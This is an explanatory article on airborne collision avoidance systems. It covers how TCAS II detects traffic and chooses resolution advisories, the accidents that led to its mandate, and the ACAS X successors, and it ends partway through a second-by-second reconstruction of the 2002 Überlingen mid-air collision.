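# Airborne collision avoidance: TCAS, the Überlingen collision and ACAS X

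## How aircraft are kept apart

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision seems likely within seconds, advises the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It works independently of air traffic control. Most airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which follows a fixed set of rules. Regulators have begun to approve a family of successors, ACAS X, which look up their advice in tables optimised in advance by computer.

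TCAS II doesn't take the controller's instructions into account, so its advice can contradict them. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS II. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Deciding which instruction should prevail is harder than it looks, partly because several people and systems work to prevent collisions, and some of them act at the same time.

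### The layers of collision prevention

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into planning, separation and collision avoidance. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation that coordinates air traffic management, describes this division and adds that chance may also prevent a collision.

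Planners first separate aircraft by altitude. In cruise, crews set their altimeters to one standard pressure and fly at flight levels, which are altitudes in hundreds of feet on that setting, so flight level 360 is 36,000 feet. The true height of a flight level varies with the weather, but it changes by about the same amount for neighbouring aircraft, so they stay separated. Eastbound and westbound traffic use different levels. Planners also lay out routes and limit how many aircraft enter a stretch of airspace at once. Conflicts still occur because routes cross and aircraft have to climb and descend through each other's levels.

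Controllers deal with the conflicts that remain. They must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation, which en route is typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller watches the radar picture, identifies aircraft that will come too close, and tells a crew by radio to turn, climb or descend. The crew read the instruction back.

A ground-based computer system, the short-term conflict alert (STCA), backs up the controller. It compares radar tracks and warns the controller on screen when two aircraft have lost separation or are about to. It doesn't suggest a solution, so the controller has to assess the situation, choose an instruction and transmit it, and the crew then have to carry it out. The radar data used for the alert refresh only every 4 to 10 seconds.

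The airborne device updates about once a second and advises the crew without going through a controller or voice radio.

The last method, and the oldest, is "see and avoid", in which pilots look out for other aircraft and steer clear of them. It requires good enough weather, and even then it can fail in several ways, according to EUROCONTROL. The pilot may see the other aircraft too late or misjudge its motion, or the other aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that defeats the avoiding action.

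Each of these safeguards can come into play before the previous one has failed. ICAO puts the controller's emergency instructions, the airborne device and the pilots' lookout all in the collision avoidance layer, and they can overlap within the same half-minute. STCA is meant to alert at least 30 seconds before the device first advises a manoeuvre, but sometimes the alert comes much later, occasionally after the advice. A controller who reacts to an STCA alert may therefore be talking to a crew who already have an instruction from the device.

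Few faults could affect both the ground alert and the airborne device at once. The only data they share are the altitude reports that aircraft transmit, so a mistake in those reports could cause errors in both.

### How one aircraft detects another

The altitude reports come from the transponder, an onboard radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. Engineers developed transponders to reply to radar stations on the ground. TCAS II interrogates nearby transponders from the air at 1030 MHz, and they reply at 1090 MHz.

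The time between question and answer gives the range. If *t* is the total delay, *d* the known time the transponder takes to respond and *c* the speed of light, then

range = *c*(*t* − *d*)/2,

where the division by two allows for the signal's going out and coming back. For an aircraft 10 nautical miles away, the travel time is about 124 millionths of a second. Repeating the measurement shows how fast the range is shrinking.

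The other aircraft reports its own altitude, so the altitude does not have to be measured from outside. A Mode A transponder replies with only an identifying code. Mode C adds the altitude from the aircraft's pressure instruments, in steps of 100 feet. Mode S can report altitude in steps of 25 feet. It also includes a permanent address for each aircraft and lets two aircraft exchange data.

The device estimates the direction of other aircraft with a directional antenna, but the estimate is too coarse to support advice to turn left or right. TCAS II therefore gives only vertical advice.

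TCAS has a nominal tracking range of 14 nautical miles. Two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots each would cover that distance in about 52 seconds. In very dense traffic the range can shrink to about 5 miles, because each unit limits its transmissions to avoid overloading the shared frequencies.

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided over Mato Grosso in Brazil while flying towards each other at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS II. The Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS had automatically gone into standby. The Boeing crashed, killing all 154 people on board, but the Embraer managed to land.

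Many aircraft now also broadcast their position, obtained from satellite navigation, through a service called ADS-B. TCAS II can use these broadcasts to interrogate other aircraft less often, but not to choose its advice. ACAS X can also use them to choose its advice, though the airliner version first checks them against its own interrogations.

### Advisories, near misses and the risk ratio

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) warns the crew that another aircraft is close. The loudspeaker announces "Traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not manoeuvre on the TA alone. A resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb", instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

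The sense of a resolution advisory (RA) is its direction, up or down. An instruction to limit a descent has an upward sense, even though the aircraft may still be going down. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages over Mode S to make sure their RAs have opposite senses. This is called coordination. TCAS II can also issue an RA against an aircraft that has an altitude-reporting transponder but no TCAS II, in which case only one crew receives advice.

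Real collisions are too rare to measure the benefit of these safeguards directly, so simulation studies count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term more loosely in incident reporting. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the FAA counts any incident in which aircraft less than 500 feet apart could have collided, or any in which a crew member officially reported a collision hazard. The two kinds of NMAC figure should not be compared, because much of this reporting is subjective and the FAA's count omits unreported incidents.

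The risk ratio puts the simulated benefit in one number:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it).

EUROCONTROL reports a risk ratio of 4.9% for TCAS II version 7.1, the current version, which is roughly a twentyfold reduction in risk. A ratio of 0% would mean a perfect device and 100% a useless one. The figure comes from modelled encounters and covers only the decision logic, so it excludes problems such as faulty surveillance.

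The numerator of the risk ratio includes both NMACs that the device failed to prevent and NMACs that it caused in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. Suppose (the split is invented) that 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without the device, and that with it 40 of them still do, while 9 harmless encounters turn into NMACs. The ratio is 49/1,000, or 4.9%. A device can therefore have a very good risk ratio and still sometimes give wrong advice that hurts people who obey it. The case for obeying depends on how the total number of NMACs with the device compares with the total without it, and on whether anyone in the cockpit could pick out the bad advice in time.

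### Safety layer and separation service

A safety layer is a system that acts only when the ordinary means of preventing an accident have failed. The airborne collision avoidance system is one. An FAA circular, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, describes TCAS II as "a last-resort airborne system".

Controllers know roughly where each flight is going, arrange traffic minutes ahead, and try to keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or several miles apart horizontally. The collision avoidance device has no flight plans and does not organize traffic. When it acts, it aims for a vertical gap of only 300 to 700 feet at closest approach, depending on altitude. An encounter it resolves successfully may well still be a loss of separation, which counts as a failure for the controller.

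For the same reason, ICAO's rules require controllers to separate aircraft equipped with TCAS II exactly as they would separate aircraft without it. If controllers could let aircraft fly closer together because TCAS II was there to catch mistakes, the device would become part of the ordinary means of preventing accidents, and the only backup would be pilots seeing the other aircraft themselves.

In practice, TCAS II can issue RAs even when separation has not failed. It projects the present motion of both aircraft forward, with no information about what their crews intend. If two aircraft are about to level off 1,000 feet apart, as the controller planned, but approach their levels fast enough, it predicts a collision and issues RAs. Controllers find these cases disruptive. A crew cannot reliably tell in the seconds available whether separation has failed.

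### The collisions behind the mandates

US airlines began work on an airborne system in 1955. The following year John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed basing alerts on time rather than distance, by dividing the range between two aircraft by their closing speed. A month later two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The accident led to the founding of the FAA in 1958 and to better radar control, but a practical airborne system took decades longer. Prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but according to the FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), they would have given so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment.

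The Beacon Collision Avoidance System of the mid-1970s removed the second obstacle by interrogating the transponders that most aircraft already had. On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 and a Cessna 172 collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, seven of them on the ground. The weather was clear and visibility was 10 miles, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The Boeing's crew had accepted responsibility for keeping the Cessna in sight, and did not tell the controller when they lost sight of it. Investigators also faulted procedures that let controllers rely on the pilots' eyes when radar separation was available, according to the FAA's account, *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172*. In 1981 the FAA decided to develop TCAS from the beacon system.

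On 31 August 1986 a DC-9 airliner and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, and 82 people died. The Piper had strayed into controlled airspace, and the way the two aircraft approached each other kept each crew from seeing the other plane. Until then the FAA had wanted airlines to adopt the collision avoidance device voluntarily, but within three weeks its head, Donald Engen, told reporters, "We're going to force the issue" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), Congress concluded from the San Diego and Cerritos collisions that aircraft needed an independent safety net against errors by both controllers and pilots.

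A 1987 law made TCAS II compulsory in US airspace for passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. The FAA first set the deadline at the end of 1991, but Congress postponed it, and the requirement took effect on 30 December 1993. Europe required TCAS II from 1 January 2000 on turbine-engined civil aeroplanes above 15,000 kg or with more than 30 passenger seats, and lowered the thresholds to 5,700 kg and 19 seats in 2005. ICAO set out to extend the requirement worldwide after two aircraft without the device collided near Charkhi Dadri in India in November 1996, killing 349 people. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry TCAS II.

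### ACAS X

The FAA has funded work on a successor since 2009. TCAS II was doing its job, but planners expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that in such traffic it would alert too often to be useful. It also demands power and climb performance that small aircraft lack. ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with an optimised table, and its designers have adapted the approach to different users:

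- ACAS Xa is the version for airliners and the direct successor to TCAS II.
- ACAS Xo is an optional addition to Xa for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where Xa alone would give too many unwanted alerts.
- ACAS Xu is for large unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns.
- ACAS sXu is for small unmanned aircraft, with a wingspan under 50 feet.
- ACAS Xr is for helicopters.
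- ACAS Xp is a possible future version for light aircraft that would only listen for position broadcasts and send no interrogations.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* brought ACAS Xa and Xo into the international standards from 3 November 2022. European rules have accepted Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 since March 2025, so an aircraft with the rule-based TCAS II may meet one with the table-based Xa, and the two devices have to coordinate their advisories.

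## How TCAS chooses an advisory

About once a second, TCAS II estimates how soon each aircraft it tracks will be closest to its own and whether the two will then be at similar heights. If a collision looks possible, it selects a direction, up or down, and then a vertical speed. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe these steps as relatively straightforward but the details as very complex, because the designers added many rules to handle sensor errors and variation in how pilots respond. The same inputs always produce the same advice, but EUROCONTROL warns that the complexity of the logic makes its exact behaviour hard to predict in real time.

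### Tracking

A Mode S transponder transmits its address unprompted once a second. TCAS picks up the address and interrogates that aircraft individually, every five seconds when it is far away and every second when it is near. Older Mode C transponders have no address, so all those within range answer the same interrogation and their replies can overlap. According to the FAA, TCAS separates the replies by sending up to 24 interrogations of increasing power, each preceded by a pulse that silences most of the transponders that have just replied.

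TCAS calculates the closing speed from successive ranges and the other aircraft's vertical speed from successive altitude reports. The vertical speed estimate can be rough when the other aircraft reports its altitude in 100-foot steps. If that aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, its reported altitude changes only every six seconds, so TCAS has to time the steps and smooth the result. About a quarter of the aircraft that Mode S radars detected were still reporting in 100-foot steps when EUROCONTROL compiled its guide. TCAS usually has its own aircraft's altitude to the nearest foot, so the two units in an encounter work from slightly different altitude data.

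### The range test

The main quantity in the logic is tau, an estimate of the time to closest approach. If *R* is the straight-line distance between the aircraft,

tau = *R* / (−d*R*/d*t*).

The minus sign makes tau positive while the range is shrinking. Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second, have a tau of 35 seconds. A time threshold works better than a distance threshold because crews need roughly the same number of seconds to react at any speed.

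The formula is unreliable when aircraft converge slowly. Suppose one airliner gains on another at 60 knots. Tau falls to 35 seconds only when they are 0.58 miles apart, and if either then turned towards the other at a third of a g, they could collide in about 18 seconds. On exactly parallel tracks the range does not shrink, so tau is infinite however close the aircraft are.

TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, which subtracts a correction from the range:

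modified tau = (*R* − DMOD²/*R*) / (−d*R*/d*t*).

DMOD, short for "distance modification", is a distance set according to altitude. Above 20,000 feet it is 1.1 miles for an RA. For the aircraft closing at 720 knots from 7 miles, the correction shortens tau by less than a second. For the pair closing at 60 knots, it increases the range at which tau reaches 35 seconds from 0.58 miles to 1.43 miles. The modified tau reaches zero when the range equals DMOD, and TCAS treats it as zero at any shorter range, so the range test passes even if the aircraft are barely converging.

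The correction allows for an intruder that accelerates towards the aircraft at a sustained *g*/3, according to *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation* (Kuchar, 2006). Starting from rest, an intruder with this acceleration covers ½ × (*g*/3) × 35², or about 2,000 metres, in 35 seconds. That is 1.1 nautical miles, which is consistent with the size of DMOD.

A little geometry shows what the correction costs. Let two aircraft fly straight with relative speed *v*, and let them be *t* seconds from passing each other at a distance *m*. Then *R*² = *m*² + *v*²*t*², and the two formulas become

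tau = *t* + *m*²/(*v*²*t*),

modified tau = *t* + (*m*² − DMOD²)/(*v*²*t*).

On a collision course *m* is zero, so plain tau is exact. The modified tau is too short by DMOD²/(*v*²*t*), an error that is negligible at high closing speeds but large at low ones.

In simulations at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre, Kuchar traced a group of near misses to this error. To predict vertical separation, TCAS projects both aircraft's altitudes to the modified tau and to the plain tau, and keeps the smaller gap. If the paths cross in altitude between those two times, it sets the gap to zero. When aircraft converge slowly, the modified tau can come more than 20 seconds too early. TCAS may then predict a crossing during the dangerous interval, although one aircraft will be clearly above the other by then, and may advise the wrong direction.

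Kuchar tested two replacement formulas, running 200,000 simulated encounters for each combination of formula, altitude band, equipment and pilot response. Both replacements resolved many slow encounters at very high altitude when the other aircraft had no TCAS, but they slightly worsened the overall risk ratio, and Kuchar concluded that the results did not support adopting either. Such encounters were also probably more common in the simulations than in real flight. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide still describes the original correction.

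TCAS also suppresses the RA if it has a reliable estimate that the horizontal distance at closest approach will exceed DMOD. This filter switches off when either aircraft manoeuvres, because the estimate is then unreliable. Apart from this filter, TCAS does not use the other aircraft's bearing to choose an advisory.

### The altitude test and the thresholds

An aircraft that passes the range test goes on to an altitude test. It passes if the vertical gap is below a fixed threshold, or if the two aircraft will reach the same altitude within a time limit. TCAS calculates the time until they reach the same altitude, called the vertical tau, by dividing the altitude difference by the vertical closing speed. If the other aircraft passes both tests in the same cycle, it becomes a threat and TCAS normally issues an RA, although poor altitude data can delay the RA.

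EUROCONTROL gives these thresholds:

| Own altitude (feet) | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | RA vertical time, level aircraft (s) | DMOD for RA (nautical miles) | Vertical threshold for RA (feet) | Target gap (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350 above ground–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
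| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 22 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

TCAS issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground. The target gap is the vertical distance an RA should produce at closest approach. If two TCAS aircraft are in different altitude bands, both use the longer warning times, but each uses the target gap for its own altitude.

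The shorter vertical limit applies to an aircraft in level flight, or to one that is climbing or descending in the same direction as the intruder but more slowly. It gives an approaching aircraft time to level off, and it means the aircraft with the higher vertical speed usually gets the first RA.

TCAS issues TAs using a simplified version of the same tests with wider limits. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the limits are 48 seconds, 1.3 miles and 850 feet. A TA normally precedes an RA by 10 to 13 seconds, but a sudden manoeuvre can trigger an RA without a preceding TA. *A TCAS-II Resolution Advisory Detection Algorithm* (Munoz, Narkawicz and Chamberlain, 2013) turned the alerting conditions into a method for predicting which flight paths will trigger an RA.

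### Direction and vertical speed

To choose the sense of the RA, TCAS extends the intruder's present path in a straight line to closest approach. It then models two responses by its own aircraft, a climb and a descent, each at 1,500 feet per minute. Both use a standard pilot response, which starts five seconds after the RA with an acceleration of 0.25 g.

From level flight, that pilot needs about three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and the aircraft then moves 25 feet vertically every second. In 35 seconds it moves about 710 feet, somewhat more than the target gap of 600. In the 25 seconds of warning available at 8,000 feet, it moves about 460 feet, against a target of 350. Each extra second the pilot takes to respond reduces these distances by 25 feet.

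TCAS normally picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap. If that direction would take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude, TCAS prefers the other direction, provided that it still achieves the target gap. Altitude-crossing RAs are rare. EUROCONTROL counted three crossing climbs or descents among 1,242 initial RAs.

TCAS next chooses the RA's strength, which is how much it restricts or changes the vertical speed. It selects the least disruptive instruction that still produces the target gap. If the aircraft is already on a safe path, TCAS announces "Monitor vertical speed" and indicates which vertical speeds to avoid. "Level off, level off" stops a climb or descent, and "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" calls for 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft is already climbing or descending faster than that in the right direction, TCAS may announce "Maintain vertical speed,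 maintain".

The FAA describes one case in which TCAS deliberately does not choose the least disruptive advisory. Version 7.0 could tell a crew to reduce their climb or descent to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, with the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", but some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1 replaces all these instructions with "Level off", which may demand a larger change than the geometry requires but makes the direction of the change clear.

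TCAS recalculates the expected gap every second. If the gap becomes too small, perhaps because the intruder has also started to descend, TCAS can strengthen the RA immediately. For instance, "Descend" can become "Increase descent, increase descent", which raises the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute. The crew now have 2.5 seconds to begin the change, accelerating at about a third of a g. With 15 seconds left before closest approach, this adds roughly 200 feet to the gap the original descent would have achieved. TCAS can also reverse the sense of an RA, under narrower conditions. Once the aircraft have reached the target gap, it weakens a climb or descent to "Level off" so that they stray no further than necessary from their assigned levels. It does not do this within the first ten seconds.

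### Coordination

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, each unit sends the other a restriction over the Mode S link to keep it from choosing the same sense. The unit sends this restriction at least once a second for as long as its RA lasts. An aircraft with an upward RA transmits "do not pass above", which leaves the other only downward RAs.

If such a message has arrived before a unit chooses a direction, the unit takes the opposite direction, except for some altitude-crossing RAs. Otherwise, it chooses from the geometry alone. The two units usually declare a threat at slightly different moments, so the earlier one sets the direction for both. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a misleading word for this, since the units transmit their choices and do not negotiate.

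Occasionally both units declare a threat at the same moment and choose the same sense. The aircraft with the lower 24-bit Mode S address then keeps its RA and the other reverses. If both crews have heard "Climb, climb", the crew of the reversing aircraft may hear "Descend, descend NOW" a second later. The rule depends on every aircraft having its own address. TCAS also ignores any track whose address matches its own, so two aircraft with the same address would have no protection against each other. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of aircraft flying with a wrong address.

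The messages coordinate only the sense of the RAs. Each unit chooses the strength of its own RA and increases it when its calculations require, so one crew may hear "Increase descent" while the other crew's "Climb" stays unchanged. The messages also don't indicate whether the crew are obeying. An aircraft may announce an upward RA while its pilots are descending, and the other unit can detect this only from the altitude reports.

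In most encounters only one aircraft receives an RA, so there is no second RA to coordinate with it. EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar data from the late 2010s, covering about 9 million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. Both aircraft received RAs in only 170 of 1,072 encounters (15.9%). In the rest, the geometry may have required only one aircraft to manoeuvre, or the other aircraft may have lacked TCAS II or had it set to give TAs only.

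### The display

Each new RA also appears on the crew's instruments. In many cockpits, a red band on the vertical speed indicator marks the speeds to avoid, and a green band marks the speed to fly. For "Descend, descend", the green band covers descent rates of 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute. Other cockpits use a red or orange outline to mark the pitch angles to avoid, and show no green target.

A separate traffic display shows the positions of nearby aircraft, with their relative heights in hundreds of feet. A yellow circle marks an aircraft that has triggered a TA, and a red square marks one that has triggered an RA. The bearing error is typically no more than 5 degrees but can exceed 30, so pilots must not use this display to choose their own avoiding turns.

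### An encounter at 30,000 feet

Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B has strayed from its assigned level and is approaching head-on at 30,200 feet. Each is flying at 360 knots, so they close at 0.2 nautical miles per second. Both carry TCAS II, and both crews respond exactly as modeled.

The units begin tracking at 14 miles, 70 seconds before closest approach. With 48 seconds left, the range is 9.6 miles and both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". A's crew see a yellow circle with "02" above it, which means B is 200 feet higher. They look for B but do not manoeuvre.

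At 35 seconds the range is 7 miles and the modified tau is 34 seconds, just under the limit. The vertical gap of 200 feet is also below the 700-foot threshold, so A's unit declares a threat. A climb would take A through B's altitude and leave it about 510 feet above B. A descent would leave it about 910 feet below B without crossing B's altitude. Staying level would keep them only 200 feet apart. A's unit therefore issues "Descend, descend" to its crew and transmits "do not pass below" to B. On its next cycle, B's unit issues "Climb, climb".

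A's pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend 30 seconds before closest approach, and B's pilot begins to climb a second later. With about 20 seconds left, the gap reaches the target of 600 feet and both units weaken their RAs to "Level off, level off". The aircraft drift a little further apart as they level, and then pass. Once the range starts to grow, both crews hear "Clear of conflict". They return to their last clearances and tell the controller.

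If B had carried only an altitude-reporting transponder and stayed at 30,200 feet, A's descent alone would have produced the 600-foot gap about 12 seconds before closest approach. One aircraft can therefore resolve many encounters on its own, as long as the other does not manoeuvre into its path.

### Alerts in safe encounters

Because of the vertical time limit, crews can receive an RA while levelling off correctly. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute to its assigned level of 30,000 feet, and another is crossing above it at 31,000. The controller has separated them correctly. At 29,250 feet, the climbing aircraft is 1,750 feet below the other and would reach its altitude in 35 seconds at the present rate of climb. If the range test passes as well, the crew hear "Level off, level off", although the autopilot was about to level off gently over the remaining 750 feet. TCAS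 cannot use the assigned level because its designers kept it independent of the flight management system.

At 1,500 feet per minute the alert would not occur, because the climbing aircraft would level off while still 40 seconds from the other's altitude, outside the 35-second limit. ICAO therefore recommends no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent when the crew know of traffic at the next level. An alert can still occur if the upper aircraft is also descending to its level at 1,500 feet per minute. The two then close at 3,000 feet per minute, and the vertical tau again falls to 35 seconds when they are 1,750 feet apart.

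"Level off" made up 64% of the initial RAs in EUROCONTROL's radar data. In more than half of those cases, the aircraft was climbing or descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute. The FAA reports that many airlines are reluctant to have crews slow the autopilot's climb or descent, because doing so burns more fuel and the aircraft might fail to capture its assigned altitude.

Parallel approaches cause a different kind of unnecessary alert. When aircraft are due to pass at some distance *m*, the term *m*²/(*v*²*t*) in the formula for tau grows without limit as *t* approaches zero, so the estimated time to collision rises while they are still converging. If TCAS used the rising value, its advisory could come too late after a sudden turn. Within 1.7 miles, it therefore caps tau at an earlier, lower value. This cap has also caused RAs between aircraft about a mile apart, and 600 feet apart in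 height, that were correctly approaching parallel runways.

Shorter warning times would prevent some of these alerts but leave less time to escape a real collision. ICAO's definition of a nuisance RA shows why the crew cannot judge for themselves which alerts are unnecessary. Above 10,000 feet, an RA counts as a nuisance unless the aircraft would, without the device, have come within 2 miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. In the example of the climbing airliner, that depends on whether it would have levelled off at 30,000 feet, which the crew of the other aircraft cannot know when an alert sounds.

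## The Überlingen collision, second by second

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots on board. Germany had delegated control of the airspace around Überlingen to the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide, so a controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

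The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed what happened from the cockpit recorders, the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer, and radio and radar recordings. Their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives all times in UTC, two hours behind local time. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, and the investigators found no malfunction in either unit.

### One controller, two workstations

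Two controllers began the night shift in Zurich at 17:50. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, where he would normally have stayed until early morning. The official procedures did not provide for this, but night staff had done it for years and management tolerated it. One of the two assistants left about ten minutes later. The remaining controller was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace, with one assistant who was not qualified to direct traffic. The controller had also taken over some duties of the supervisor, who had finished work at about 21:00.

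That night, technicians were changing how the centre divided its upper airspace into sectors. At 21:13 they began switching the controller's workstation to a fallback radar mode. The screen still showed the aircraft, but the computer no longer matched each radar target to its flight plan, and the visual short-term conflict alert no longer appeared. The controller remembered that fallback mode required 7 nautical miles of horizontal separation instead of 5, but he did not know that he had lost the visual alert. Nothing on the screen indicated it, and the written instructions, which he had not read, were unclear about it. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once, when two aircraft came within 6.5 miles.

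The technicians also needed to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first because he was using them. He agreed a few minutes later, when the departing system manager asked again and assured him that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes. The lines went dead at 21:23, and nobody had warned the neighbouring centres. A backup system used the public telephone network, but it developed a fault, and calls coming in on the direct lines could not transfer to it.

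Then a delayed Airbus A320 approached Friedrichshafen, on Lake Constance. Neither controller had known about it when the second one went to rest. The remaining controller had to handle the Airbus on a different radio frequency from the next workstation, so he rolled his chair back and forth between two radar screens set to different scales. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other and sometimes called at the same time. He tried seven times to reach the Friedrichshafen tower on the faulty backup line to say that the Airbus was coming, then decided to have the Airbus crew contact the tower themselves.

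A second system manager on duty in the room and a technical expert standing close by could have helped the controller, but nobody had told him what they were there for, and he took them for technicians. Three aircraft did not seem too many to handle, so he did not consider calling his colleague back from the lounge.

### Five minutes at the same level

The Boeing's crew first called Zurich at 21:21:50 and asked to climb to flight level 360. The controller approved the climb at 21:26:36, and they reached the level at 21:29:50. They did not report reaching it, and no rule required them to. The Tupolev's crew, already at flight level 360, first called Zurich at 21:30:11. The aircraft were then about 64 nautical miles apart, on tracks that crossed at right angles.

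The controller did not notice the conflict. He had a paper strip for each flight, but the strips showed no point where the two routes crossed, and controllers had since cleared both aircraft to fly more direct routes. He could have found the conflict only by comparing the strips with the radar picture, but he was busy with the Airbus.

The conflict would have been easy to resolve, since the controller's strip for the Tupolev already showed a descent to flight level 350 a little further on. BFU calculated that, at a normal descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, the controller had to order that descent by 21:33:49 to preserve separation. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, about 45 seconds before that deadline.

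An alert appeared at 21:33:24 in Karlsruhe, the German centre that was to take over the Boeing. From 21:33:36 the controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, even using the priority button, and heard first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. The direct lines were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody had told the Zurich controller that he could use them. In the 48 seconds before the collision, three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen went unanswered.

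Karlsruhe could also transmit on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him. BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to the emergency frequency.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict before the other aircraft's crew did. Five men were in the cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat. An instructor in the right seat handled the radio and, in the BFU's view, was the pilot in command, because the commander was making a supervised flight to Barcelona. A navigator and a flight engineer were in their usual places, and a copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind the commander.

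At about 21:33 they saw an aircraft on their TCAS display, some 27 miles away and approaching from the left. Everyone except the flight engineer discussed its position and altitude. At 21:34:36 the commander said he had it in sight, and two seconds later he pointed out that the display showed a height difference of zero.

The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev. At 21:34:24 the copilot, who was flying, said he was going to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit and handed control to the commander. The Tupolev was then 13.6 miles away. The Boeing's display could show traffic out to 16 miles, but investigators could not determine what range the crew had selected. No procedure required the crew to keep watching the display, since TCAS announces a conflict aloud.

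### The last fifty seconds

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event | Who was unaware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS issues a TA in both cockpits | The controller |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend to flight level 350 | Probably the Boeing's copilot, who is out of his seat |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues "Climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "Descend, descend" in the Boeing | The controller; each crew hears only its own RA |
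| 21:35:00 | 32 | The audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich | Everyone in the control room |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order and the Tupolev's instructor acknowledges it | Probably the Boeing's copilot, who has no headset on |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "Increase descent" in the Boeing | The controller and the Tupolev's crew |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew of traffic at their "2 o'clock"; it is at 10 o'clock | The controller does not realise his mistake |
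| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | The controller; the Tupolev's crew do not react |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "Increase climb" in the Tupolev | The controller and the Boeing's crew |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The controller, who is dealing with the Airbus |

The controller gave his first order only seven seconds after the TAs, but he cannot have seen them, because TCAS did not yet transmit its advisories to the ground. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), written for EUROCONTROL, Chris Johnson notes that the BFU never explains what alerted the controller. He finds the timing too close for coincidence and suggests that the controller overheard something on the radio. The transcript of the last minute, in the appendices to the BFU report, contains no such call, but it shows that the controller had just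 finished an exchange with the Airbus, so he may simply have looked back at the other two aircraft.

The controller said, "descend flight level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic". The transmission took almost eight seconds, and the instructor told the commander to descend before it ended. The commander had pushed the control column forward by 21:34:56, when the two TCAS units issued their RAs.

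The TCAS units had chosen the directions from a height difference of only about 50 feet. Both aircraft had been flying level, and the Boeing, which was lower, received the downward RA so that their paths would not cross. The Tupolev had only just begun to descend, too late to affect the choice.

The Tupolev's crew now had the controller's order to descend and an RA to climb. The copilot said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?"

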